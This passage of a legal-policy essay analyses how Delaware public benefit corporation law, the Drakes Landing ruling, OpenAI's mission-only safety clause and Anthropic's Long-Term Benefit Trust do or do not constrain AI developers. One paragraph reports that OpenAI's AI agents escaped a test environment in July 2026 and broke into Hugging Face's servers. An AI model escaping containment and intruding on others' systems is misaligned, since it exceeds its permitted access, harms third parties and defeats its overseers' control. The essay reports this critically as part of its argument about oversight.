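Delaware created the PBC in 2013, and its Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes, first ruled on the duties of a PBC's directors on 29 July 2026. The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to students. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) describes the case in detail.

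In early 2025 MPower was short of cash and about to fall below the minimum balance it had promised its lenders. Two investment funds, which held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its common stock, offered new money if they could convert their debt into shares. The conversion would raise their ownership to nearly 85% and cut the other shareholders' from 74.5% to 15%. MPower's board appointed a committee of three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, looked for better offers and then approved a loan of roughly $28 million on the funds' terms. Other shareholders sued the committee for breach of duty.

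They relied on the *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 Delaware case, under which directors who sell control of a company must get shareholders the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would contradict their statutory duty to balance. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), lawyers at Wachtell Lipton wrote that PBC directors "can and must balance". This part of the ruling is good evidence that section 365(a) creates a legal duty, because the balancing requirement displaced one of the best-known rules in Delaware company law.

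The rest of the ruling shows how hard the duty is to enforce. The judge dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not alleged facts that would defeat the safe harbour. They accepted that the committee was disinterested but argued that it had not searched the market thoroughly enough. The judge reasoned that directors who must balance three interests have to inform themselves about all three, and the complaint dealt only with price. The shareholders also argued that the committee had not balanced anything, but they first raised this in a later brief and without supporting facts.

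It is unclear how that reasoning would apply to a safety case. Read strictly, it would require a plaintiff to show that directors had failed to inform themselves about any of the three interests. A shareholder who proved that a board had never discussed a model's risks would then lose if the board had studied the revenue forecasts, as boards nearly always do. A more natural reading is that the complaint must address the balance as a whole, which it would do by alleging that the board left the public out altogether. Simmerman and colleagues describe the plaintiffs' failure similarly, writing that they did not challenge the totality of the committee's balancing obligations.

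The judge also interpreted the words about "ordinary, sound judgment" as a test for waste, an "extreme and rarely satisfied" standard under which the company must have received essentially nothing in exchange. That test suits a financing, where a court can compare what the company gave with what it got. It suits safety decisions badly, because a company that released a dangerous model would usually earn a great deal from it, and the more it earned, the further the decision would be from waste. If later courts apply the test literally, challenges will fail when a board has endangered the public for a large profit.

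The ruling is a weak precedent for such a case, though. It came from a trial court, and the shareholders wanted more money; nobody accused MPower of betraying its students. The judge left open whether courts should apply a more demanding review, which he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", when a PBC's board sells control. Under that review, a court might ask whether the directors' balancing of interests fell outside a "range of reasonableness". The dismissal was with prejudice, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026), so these plaintiffs cannot refile their claims. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs whose shares trade publicly or soon will, so another dispute may arise soon.

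### How OpenAI's clause replaces balancing

On safety and security, OpenAI's certificate replaces balancing with the mission-only clause. Not For Private Gain located the clause in the second paragraph of Article III of the certificate, which OpenAI filed in Delaware on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI's directors were deciding whether to release the model that could break into hospitals, they could not consider the revenue, however large. They could still release the model if they honestly thought that hospitals and everyone else would be better off.

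A breach of this clause would be easier to prove than a failure to balance under section 365(a), where a shareholder has to challenge the board's judgment as a whole. Board minutes that recorded a discussion of a competitor's launch date or the next funding round would be evidence of a breach. A director who knowingly broke a restriction in the company's certificate would also struggle to claim good faith.

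The clause is what remains of a wider rule that, until 2025, put the mission ahead of profit in everything OpenAI's for-profit arm did. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to insist on an equally wide duty in the new company's certificate. It cited section 102(b)(1) of the corporation statute, which lets a certificate include any provision for managing the business or defining the directors' powers, as long as it is not contrary to Delaware law. OpenAI adopted the duty only for safety and security. The MOU ties the clause to section 141(a), on the board's power to manage the company, rather than to section 102(b)(1).

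It is unclear whether Delaware law allows the clause. Section 365(a) requires a PBC's board to balance three interests, but OpenAI's certificate forbids the board to consider one of them. An investor could therefore argue that the clause is "contrary to the laws of this State". *Drakes Landing* gives this argument some support, since the judge refused to make PBC directors pursue price alone because the statute requires them to balance. A rule that they must pursue the mission alone seems to conflict with the statute in the same way. Section 361 also helps the investor's argument, because it gives the PBC rules priority where they differ from the general corporation law, and section 141(a) is part of the general law.

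OpenAI and the attorneys general would have several good answers. Judges created the *Revlon* rule and applied it whether or not shareholders wanted it, while the clause is in a certificate that every investor could read before buying shares. The duty in section 365(a) also concerns how the board manages the company as a whole, so a company that gives the mission priority on safety and weighs profit in its other decisions has arguably struck a balance in advance. And the duty falls on the PBC's own board, whereas the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit. Section 141(a) lets a certificate give some of a board's powers to other people, so the committee could probably ignore shareholders' interests even if a court decided that the PBC's directors could not.

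The clause will probably survive, but the argument that saves it, that it strikes the balance in advance, could also help OpenAI resist enforcement. The safe harbour in section 365(b) protects decisions that involve the balancing requirement. If safety decisions are outside that requirement, directors who broke the clause could not use the safe harbour. If the clause is itself a form of balancing, they could, and a plaintiff would again have to prove that no sensible person would have agreed with them.

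The reach of the clause also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain (September 2026) noted that OpenAI had not published its interpretation of the term, and asked it to disclose whether the SSC had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. A military contract might raise obvious security questions, or OpenAI might classify it as an ordinary sale, which would leave the directors free to weigh the revenue.

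### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic describes its directors as balancing shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, which is the ordinary duty under section 365(a). Because that duty leaves much to the directors' judgment, the company focused on who chooses them. At the close of its Series C funding round, it amended its charter to create a special Class T stock for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements should keep them free of any financial interest in the company. In 2023, the Harvard forum described the Trust as having the power to elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

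Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, published on 26 October 2026, sets out how this will work once outside investors can buy shares. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which it cannot sell and which earns nothing. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

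The founders will also dominate the vote for the other shareholders' three seats. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders run a company that holds one Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. According to the filing, the Trust's directors will make up a majority of the board, but that majority depends on the seventh seat, which the Trust cannot fill with someone the founders reject. The founders in turn need the Trust's nomination, so the arrangement is closer to a mutual veto over the deciding vote than to control by the trustees.

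That balance may change. If fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the Class F share for nothing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Until then, he writes, the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also sees the Trust more as a body for good governance than for AI safety. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly told the press that the Trust could hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point.

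The Trust's one clear advantage over the OpenAI Foundation is that its trustees gain nothing if Anthropic's shares rise. The Foundation holds shares and a warrant for more, and Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. But the Trust's power is over who sits on the board, whereas OpenAI's SSC can halt a particular release, and OpenAI's directors have a duty to ignore profit when they decide on safety. If Anthropic's directors released a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees could replace the three directors they elect, but the new directors would have the same duty to balance as the old ones.

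### Why permission can matter without a lawsuit

The usual defence of the PBC form is mainly that it protects cautious boards from lawsuits. Since only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, the most likely plaintiff at an AI company is an investor who thinks the directors gave up too much money for safety. The safe harbour that makes it hard to punish a board for neglecting its mission gives a cautious board the same protection. An informed and disinterested decision to delay a model for six months would survive almost any challenge, even if the company lost its lead as a result.

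The protection is most valuable when someone offers to buy the company. Suppose a rival offered Anthropic's shareholders a large premium and planned to disband the company's safety teams. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who had decided to sell control would have to seek the best price. After *Drakes Landing*, a PBC's directors can reject a higher offer because of what the buyer would do with the technology. They have this power even if nobody sues to enforce the mission.

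A PBC also warns its investors before they buy. Anthropic's draft filing told them that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with" their financial interests in the short, medium or long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Investors who bought shares after that warning would find it hard to claim that the company misled them by putting safety first. Anthropic's PBC status is a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and could lead some investors to value the stock lower. Investors would have no reason to do that if they thought PBC status changed nothing.

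Anthropic has given up some sales without a court order. In April 2026 it limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, and the US government moved to restrict its business with the company after the company opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports both from the filing. At OpenAI, the SSC has also acted without a court order. Not For Private Gain records that its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

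It is harder to show that the corporate form caused these decisions. Courts give directors of ordinary companies wide latitude too, and such directors could have justified restricting a hacking tool as a way to avoid lawsuits and protect the company's reputation. Anthropic's founders also have enough votes to withstand most pressure from investors, whatever the statute allows. The permission in section 365(a) makes the clearest difference when directors openly admit that caution will never profit shareholders. Neither company's public record contains a decision that plainly fits this description.

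Critics of the form object that permission helps only directors who already want to use it. In a May 2025 letter signed by Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs, Not For Private Gain called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice" and noted that no reported case showed a shareholder enforcing it. *Drakes Landing* does not resolve this objection, because the shareholders in that case were asking for a better price.

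The letter also explained why control over the board does not solve the problem. A director appointed to a PBC by a nonprofit has the same duty to balance as one appointed by investors, and might conclude in good conscience that profit should prevail. The nonprofit could dismiss that director, but the replacement would face the same circumstances and duty. This was a strong objection to OpenAI's announced plan at the time. The mission-only clause has since resolved it for safety and security, but the objection still applies to OpenAI's other decisions and to Anthropic's Trust on all matters.

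Competition adds to the critics' case. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says it also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. A board that believes this can weigh the mission carefully, decide that falling behind would be worse for humanity, and satisfy section 365 every time. A company that doesn't want even this duty can ask its shareholders to give up PBC status.

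The statute allows founders to do much more than the minimum. They can make directors liable for failing to balance the required interests, publish the company's statements and submit them to an outside certifier. Not For Private Gain suggested going further by writing an enforcement regime into OpenAI's certificate, with oversight at least as independent as that of the attorneys general. A safety mission backed this way would depend much less on who was on the board and whether a state official was paying attention.

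## The case that neither constrains the company

A sceptic can accept that the MOU is a contract and that a PBC's directors have a duty to balance, and still expect OpenAI to behave like any other company that has to raise money. Some objections are to the duty itself, because the charter and the conditions leave out important decisions or let OpenAI judge its own compliance. Others are that the powers these documents create may go unused, because the people who hold those powers also direct the business. Better drafting could repair the duty, but getting the powers used would take different directors or an attorney general who was ready to sue.

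### Control on paper

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, has argued for years that the nonprofit does not really control OpenAI. In January 2024 he asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI should keep its nonprofit status, and Insurance Journal (2024) quoted him as saying that "for-profit interests defeated non-profit considerations" when Altman returned. When the restructuring closed, he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*).

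His main evidence is the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023. Verfassungsblog (2026) attributes the board's defeat to pressure from Microsoft, while the nonprofits and unions that petitioned Bonta in 2025 blamed employees' financial stakes in the company. OpenAI's lawyers called the claim about employees "outrageous" and unsupported. Whoever is right, the board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and still gave way within days. No drafting error explains that, so this objection concerns the will of those who hold the legal powers.

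Dismissing him would now be harder. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors must agree, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The account relies on David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk. The PBC had eight non-employee directors in September 2026, so any three could have blocked the dismissal. The Foundation could get around the threshold by replacing PBC directors who refused, but that is a more drastic step than a single vote.

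Weissman also thinks the new structure could make OpenAI less accountable than an ordinary company, whose shareholders can vote out the directors. At OpenAI, only the Foundation can choose them. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, he predicted that the Foundation would not use this power and that its shares would always be aligned with management. The company's leaders would then answer to neither investors nor the public. Not For Private Gain similarly argued that if directors were mainly loyal to the PBC, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors would chiefly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

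In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers defended the arrangement by telling Bonta that the nonprofit would be able to remove the PBC's directors "at any time, for any reason". They compared it to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser and earns revenue from partners such as Google. The comparison is good evidence that a charity may run a business this way, but weaker evidence of control at OpenAI, because Mozilla's foundation owns all of its company and has no outside investors to satisfy.

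A better reply is Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delays the SSC formally requested. Not For Private Gain also quotes him as saying that the committee's requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. Weissman's claim that there is no evidence of nonprofit control is therefore no longer true as worded. But OpenAI has not disclosed why the committee wanted the delays, and Kolter said nobody had pushed back, so his testimony does not show what would happen if management resisted.

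### The same people on both boards

In September 2026, before its latest appointment, the Foundation had ten directors, nine of whom also sat on the PBC's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, told CalMatters that she saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the arrangement (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California. Critics say it’s full of holes*). Orson Aguilar, who directs the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, said the nonprofit still operated under the influence of the business it was supposed to oversee.

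Suppose the PBC's board hears on Monday that OpenAI would lose its lead and a round of funding if it delayed a model by three months. On Tuesday some of the same people meet as the SSC and have to disregard the money when they decide whether the model needs three more months of testing.

Directors who sit on both boards owe a duty in each role. On safety and security the duties coincide, because the mission-only clause binds the PBC's directors too, so the overlap does not weaken them. The objection is that people who spend most of their time on the company's commercial problems, even honest people, will come to judge safety in terms of those problems. Not For Private Gain doubted that even the most conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart.

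One argument for having directors sit on both boards is that it avoids fragmented governance, the purpose given in Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission*. Another is that these directors know what the company is planning, whereas a wholly separate board might learn about a dangerous model only when the company chose to mention it.

To limit the damage, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on the duties they owe in each role. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so part of it comes from an officer of the company that the directors are supposed to oversee. Training can remove the excuse of ignorance and would make a later breach harder to defend, but it does not change what a director stands to lose by annoying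 colleagues.

The separate chair is a stronger safeguard, because Kolter gets the PBC board's information without its commercial responsibility. However, he was only one of the four committee members OpenAI had named at the time of the restructuring, and the other three would all have been on the PBC's board. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that he hoped for a truly independent body.

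The balance improved in September 2026, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A director who says this publicly on the day he joins is unlikely to approve decisions automatically. If the committee's other members have not changed, though, he and Kolter still have two of its five votes.

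Both are also part-time. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the Foundation had no chief executive. The Foundation could easily get help, because paragraph 13 of the MOU requires the PBC to supply staff free of charge and lets the Foundation's board decide if the two disagree about how much is reasonable. The board could, for example, insist on twenty engineers to check the company's safety tests. If the board has never asked for help, that is the clearest sign that it lacks the will to oversee the company, because the power is strong and using it would cost the Foundation nothing.

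OpenAI may have provided help without announcing it. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, which the nonprofit was never meant to conduct, but his description leaves out the approval right that both attorneys general had insisted on.

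In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the company's servers. The attack makes the shortage of staff more worrying. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The group could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

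### Who decides that a director is independent

The MOU requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent. They may not be employees or managers, and they may have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment "in the determination of the PBC Board". In other words, the board decides whether its own members are independent. Not For Private Gain listed six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

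| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive; invests in its partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
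| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI added Vélez and Vince in July 2026 as it prepared for a possible stock-market listing. If every tie in the table disqualified a director, only three of the PBC's nine directors would be independent. A majority is five, so the board can meet the condition only if at least two directors in the table count as independent.

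Some of the ties are more serious than others. A bank that buys software from OpenAI gains little from a reckless release and could suffer from one, since hackers attack banks. Taylor's company depends directly on OpenAI's models, so a long delay could hurt its product. The standard leaves these distinctions to the board, and OpenAI has published neither its criteria nor the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

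Part of the objection is to the duty itself, because the condition depends on the board's opinion of whether directors are independent. If it required them to be independent in fact, an attorney general could prove a breach by showing that they had a compromising interest. As written, the attorney general would probably have to show that the board had not reached its opinion honestly. A court would be unlikely to let the board call anyone it liked independent, but it would give the board more room than it would under an objective test. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to scrutinise these decisions themselves, which they can do at the regular meetings without going to court.

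### Shareholders' power to remove directors

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. Under Article V of the certificate of incorporation, two-thirds of the shareholders' votes can also remove a director, although the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that investors could use this power against directors they thought too devoted to the mission.

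The Foundation's stake makes a removal difficult. If the Foundation had voted its original 26% against one, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, including Microsoft, would have had to vote in favour. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22%, which would lower the required proportion to roughly 86%. The Foundation would need more than a third of the votes to block a removal on its own, so further dilution would weaken its protection.

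Investors who succeeded in removing a director would not get to choose the replacement. The Foundation could appoint someone equally devoted to the mission, and the investors would have to gather the votes again. They also have no say over the Foundation's own board. If they removed an SSC member from the PBC's board, that person could stay on the committee and would no longer have the conflict that comes from serving on both.

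The power is therefore more useful as a threat than as a way to take over the board. A director who wants to keep a prestigious seat might avoid a fight with investors, and nobody outside would know. The director's legal duty would be the same, so this objection is about directors' willingness to act on it. It is also hard to reconcile with Weissman's complaint that shareholders have too little power over OpenAI's management. Both problems could arise only if the Foundation were too passive to check management and investors were united enough to punish the few directors who tried to.

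### What the warrant rewards

The Foundation's warrant gives it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold. The PBC was worth about $500 billion when the restructuring closed, so a tenfold rise would value it at about $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. Reaching that in 15 years requires growth of nearly 17% a year. The Foundation would get nothing from the warrant if the price rose only ninefold, so it would have a reason to take risks if the price were close to the threshold.

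How much this rewards speed depends on terms that OpenAI has not fully disclosed. OpenAI describes the test as growth of more than tenfold "after 15 years". If the price counts only at the end of that period, releasing a model three months early would hardly affect the result. Not For Private Gain reads the test as growth within 15 years, in which case faster growth could bring the shares sooner. Either way, the Foundation gains from a higher share price through its ordinary stake. Under the old structure, it was entitled to all profit above the caps, which also rewarded enormous commercial success.

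The mission-only clause answers this objection legally because the Foundation is a stockholder, so an SSC member who approved a release to make the warrant pay out would break the rule. But the Foundation would spend the money on charity, so a director could sincerely believe that a larger endowment served humanity and hence the mission. That belief would be hard to disprove, and a well-meaning person would find it easier to accept than a plainly greedy motive. The warrant doesn't change the directors' duty, but it makes them more tempted to misapply it.

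Weissman also worried about the grants themselves. He expected the Foundation to work like a corporate foundation, doing some good while advancing the company's interests. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain noted that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying their shares from their businesses, while OpenAI's contribution came from its charity. But the group also thought the Foundation's chosen areas fit the mission, and it praised several of the people hired to run them.

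### What the documents leave out

Some objections would hold even if the board were perfectly independent, because the mission-only clause is limited in scope. The PBC's directors can still put profit ahead of the mission in decisions about advertising, prices or lobbying. A company could follow the clause strictly in every release while spending heavily to defeat laws that would require the same of its rivals.

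The nonprofit also lost some of its control over whether AGI is sold, which had seemed central to its purpose. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's licence did not cover them, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market. Under the new agreement, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, Microsoft keeps some commercial rights through 2032 to products made after AGI. The nonprofit can still stop an unsafe AGI system, but it has no separate right to block the sale of a safe one on the grounds that selling it would be bad for humanity.

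OpenAI's lawyers defended the balance as a way to give investors accountability while "ensuring fidelity to OpenAI's mission" through the nonprofit's control. This defense has some legal basis, because the Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission in everything the Foundation does, including choosing the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain argued that an attorney general could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, and lobbying against safety laws could be part of the evidence. But the attorney general would have to show that the Foundation had betrayed its duty by leaving someone in place, which is much harder than showing that a director had broken a rule on lobbying.

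The SSC's powers are only partly public, because OpenAI has not published the written consent of September 2024 or the contract that gives the committee its approval right. An outsider cannot tell, for example, whether the committee must approve a risky internal test or only a release.

The committee's most important power, to halt a release, does not depend on the unpublished consent because it is stated in the MOU itself. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, although he wanted to see who would serve on it and how active they would be. Duties in an unpublished document still apply, and the secrecy mainly means that the public has to rely on OpenAI and the attorneys general to notice a breach.

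### What the sceptics wanted instead

Marc Toberoff, Musk's lead lawyer, said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal. The MOU contains no such claim and leaves the parties' rights in other litigation untouched. Musk, who owns a competitor, has since lost his lawsuit, according to Arroyo's *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (2026).

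The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. It cited as a precedent Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Weissman wanted the attorneys general to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit and give its shares and the value of its controlling interest to new charities.

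Either remedy would produce a charity whose directors had no reason to protect OpenAI's management. But if the new charities received only money and shares, nobody acting for the public could halt a release. That was also the main defect of OpenAI's December 2024 plan, and Not For Private Gain considered the approval right over safety the most important improvement on it. The sceptics' evidence that the Foundation has used its powers too little is a strong argument for replacing its directors or giving them staff, but a weaker one for abolishing the powers.

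## Who can bring a case

If the Foundation's directors don't use their powers, someone else has to go to court, and few people have the right to. Shareholders of the PBC can sue over the duty to balance only if they hold a large enough stake. The attorneys general can sue over the nonprofit's duty to its mission. Donors, employees and members of the public need a legal claim of their own or an attorney general's permission.

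### How many shares a plaintiff needs

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law bars any lawsuit to enforce the balancing duty unless the plaintiffs own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the plaintiffs need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. They can pool their shares to meet the threshold.

The rule used to be looser. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) provided that holders of 2% "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", meaning one on the company's behalf. A smaller shareholder could have argued that they could still bring other kinds of lawsuit. Delaware's legislature rewrote the section in 2020, and in the current Delaware Code the 2% requirement covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

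For a company worth $100 million, the two tests are identical, because 2% of $100 million is $2 million. They differ widely for the leading AI developers. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, which would make a 2% stake worth about $17 billion.

| Value of the company | Cost of 2% of the shares | $2 million as a share of the company |
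|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 million | 2% |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | 0.002% |
| $852 billion (OpenAI, May 2026) | About $17 billion | About 0.0002% |

Anthropic's threshold before a listing is $2 billion for every $100 billion that the company is worth.

At OpenAI, the Foundation and Microsoft each hold far more than 2%. Any other investor with a $17 billion holding could also sue. Employees could combine their shares, but reaching that amount would take about 1,700 people with $10 million each. Unexercised options would not count, because they are not outstanding shares. Microsoft profits when OpenAI releases products, so it has little reason to sue the board for releasing one too early. The Foundation's purpose gives it a reason to sue, but most of its directors also sit on the board it would be suing.

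At Anthropic, the qualifying shareholders probably include Amazon and Google, which have each invested billions of dollars. The Long-Term Benefit Trust does not qualify, because the threshold in section 367 is based on shares, not votes, and the Trust holds a single Class T share. A stock market listing would not help, since the Trust cannot sell that share, which therefore has no market value. The trustees can choose directors, but the Trust cannot sue those directors for failing to balance the company's public benefit with other interests.

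### What a listing changes

Once a company's shares trade on an exchange, 200 people with $10,000 of stock each can together meet the $2 million threshold. Almost any pension fund or large charity can meet it alone, and a group worried about safety could buy enough stock to qualify.

Section 367 leaves in place the other conditions for derivative suits, including section 327, which requires a plaintiff to have owned shares at the time of the disputed decision. A group that bought shares the week after a disastrous release could not bring a derivative suit over that release. The group must also hold the required $2 million of stock on the day of filing, so if the disaster halved the share price, a group that had held $3 million of stock would need more shares to sue.

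Investors who think a company has been too cautious can use the lower threshold as easily as those who think it has been reckless. Before a listing, the higher threshold protects a cautious board from suits by small investors. After a listing, the board has to rely mainly on the safe harbour for informed and disinterested decisions. A listing also exposes the company to federal securities suits, which require no minimum holding. A shareholder who bought because of a false statement about safety testing could seek damages for the loss, but the money would compensate investors, not the people the model had harmed.

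### Hurdles after the threshold

In a derivative suit the claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must first ask the board to bring it or show that asking would be futile. To show futility in Delaware, the shareholder must give specific reasons to doubt the impartiality of at least half of the directors in considering the request, which means five directors on a board of nine.

One accepted reason for letting stockholders sue without the board's approval is that a director faces a substantial risk of personal liability. Section 365(c) largely removes that risk for directors without a conflict of interest, so a court would normally trust them to decide whether the company should sue. The business ties that Not For Private Gain listed at OpenAI might help a plaintiff, but only if they were serious enough to affect a director's judgment about the particular release.

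Section 365(c) does not specify whose conflict of interest matters, as the judge noted in a footnote in *Drakes Landing* that is discussed in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026). If only the directors who made the decision count, a company can protect itself by giving the decision to a committee without conflicts. If the whole board counts, the others could lose their protection because of a conflicted director who took no part. The defendants had not raised the point, so the judge did not decide it.

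A shareholder who brings a direct claim, for harm to shareholders themselves, does not have to make the request to the board. Safety cases fit poorly as either direct claims or claims on the company's behalf. A reckless release may earn the company money, leaving it with no loss to recover, and most of the people harmed will not be shareholders. A plaintiff would probably have to seek an order that the directors reconsider their decision, and would have to do so quickly, because a company cannot easily recall a model once other people have copies.

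The shareholders who sued in *Drakes Landing* easily met the ownership threshold, with roughly 30% of MPower. Groups holding more than half of the stock had objected to the financing in writing and demanded a vote, and the company's own lawyers and chief executive had also recommended one. The committee approved the deal without a vote, and the judge still dismissed the case before the plaintiffs could demand any evidence.

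Part of the problem was that the plaintiffs had not first asked to see the company's books and records, which the judge twice noted they could have done. Section 220 of the corporation law lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect certain records. Section 367 does not mention such requests, so someone who owns far less than 2% of the shares could probably make one. At an AI company, the minutes might show whether the board had discussed a model's risks. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) advises boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. A board that takes this advice will be harder to sue, even if the discussion was not serious.

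Shareholders would find it no easier to sue outsiders who influenced a decision. The shareholders in *Drakes Landing* accused the two lenders of helping the committee to breach its duty. Because section 365(b) deems directors who meet its conditions to have satisfied their duties, the judge found that there was no breach the lenders could have assisted. By the same logic, a shareholder could not sue an investor for pressing a board to release a model early if the board's decision qualified for the safe harbour. Glover and Korn add that the ruling leaves open claims against controlling shareholders for their own conduct, and the Foundation might be a controlling shareholder.

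Apart from *Drakes Landing*, no suit over the balancing duty has yet produced a substantial ruling.

### Whether the threshold applies to the mission-only clause

Section 367 restricts only suits "to enforce the balancing requirement". A shareholder would not need a 2% stake to sue for the statement that section 366 requires every two years, and the Foundation does not need one to enforce its contract with the PBC on the SSC's approval right.

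A claim under OpenAI's mission-only clause may also fall outside the minimum shareholding requirement for balancing suits. If the directors discussed revenue when deciding whether to release a dangerous model, a shareholder could accuse them of breaching the company's certificate of incorporation, which is a different wrong from failing to balance interests properly. A former employee with a few shares could then sue, subject to the ordinary rules for derivative suits.

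OpenAI would probably reply that the clause only settles in advance how the board balances interests in one class of decisions, so a suit to enforce it is a suit to enforce balancing. OpenAI could add that the legislature included the words "any other type of action" to stop small shareholders from getting around the threshold by relabelling their claims. But those words widen the kinds of lawsuit the section covers without changing the duty. On the text alone, the shareholder has the better argument.

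This argument would be risky for the shareholder, however. If a court agrees that the clause is not a form of balancing, the threshold no longer applies, but the clause also loses its best defence against an investor who argues that it contradicts section 365(a). OpenAI, by contrast, has to defend the clause as part of the balancing duty if it wants the threshold to apply, and so cannot easily disown the clause later.

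A court could avoid the dilemma by treating the clause as both a valid way to balance and a separate promise in the certificate that any shareholder can enforce. No court has decided the question. It matters most while OpenAI is unlisted, because a shareholder who couldn't sue with a single share would then need a $17 billion stake.

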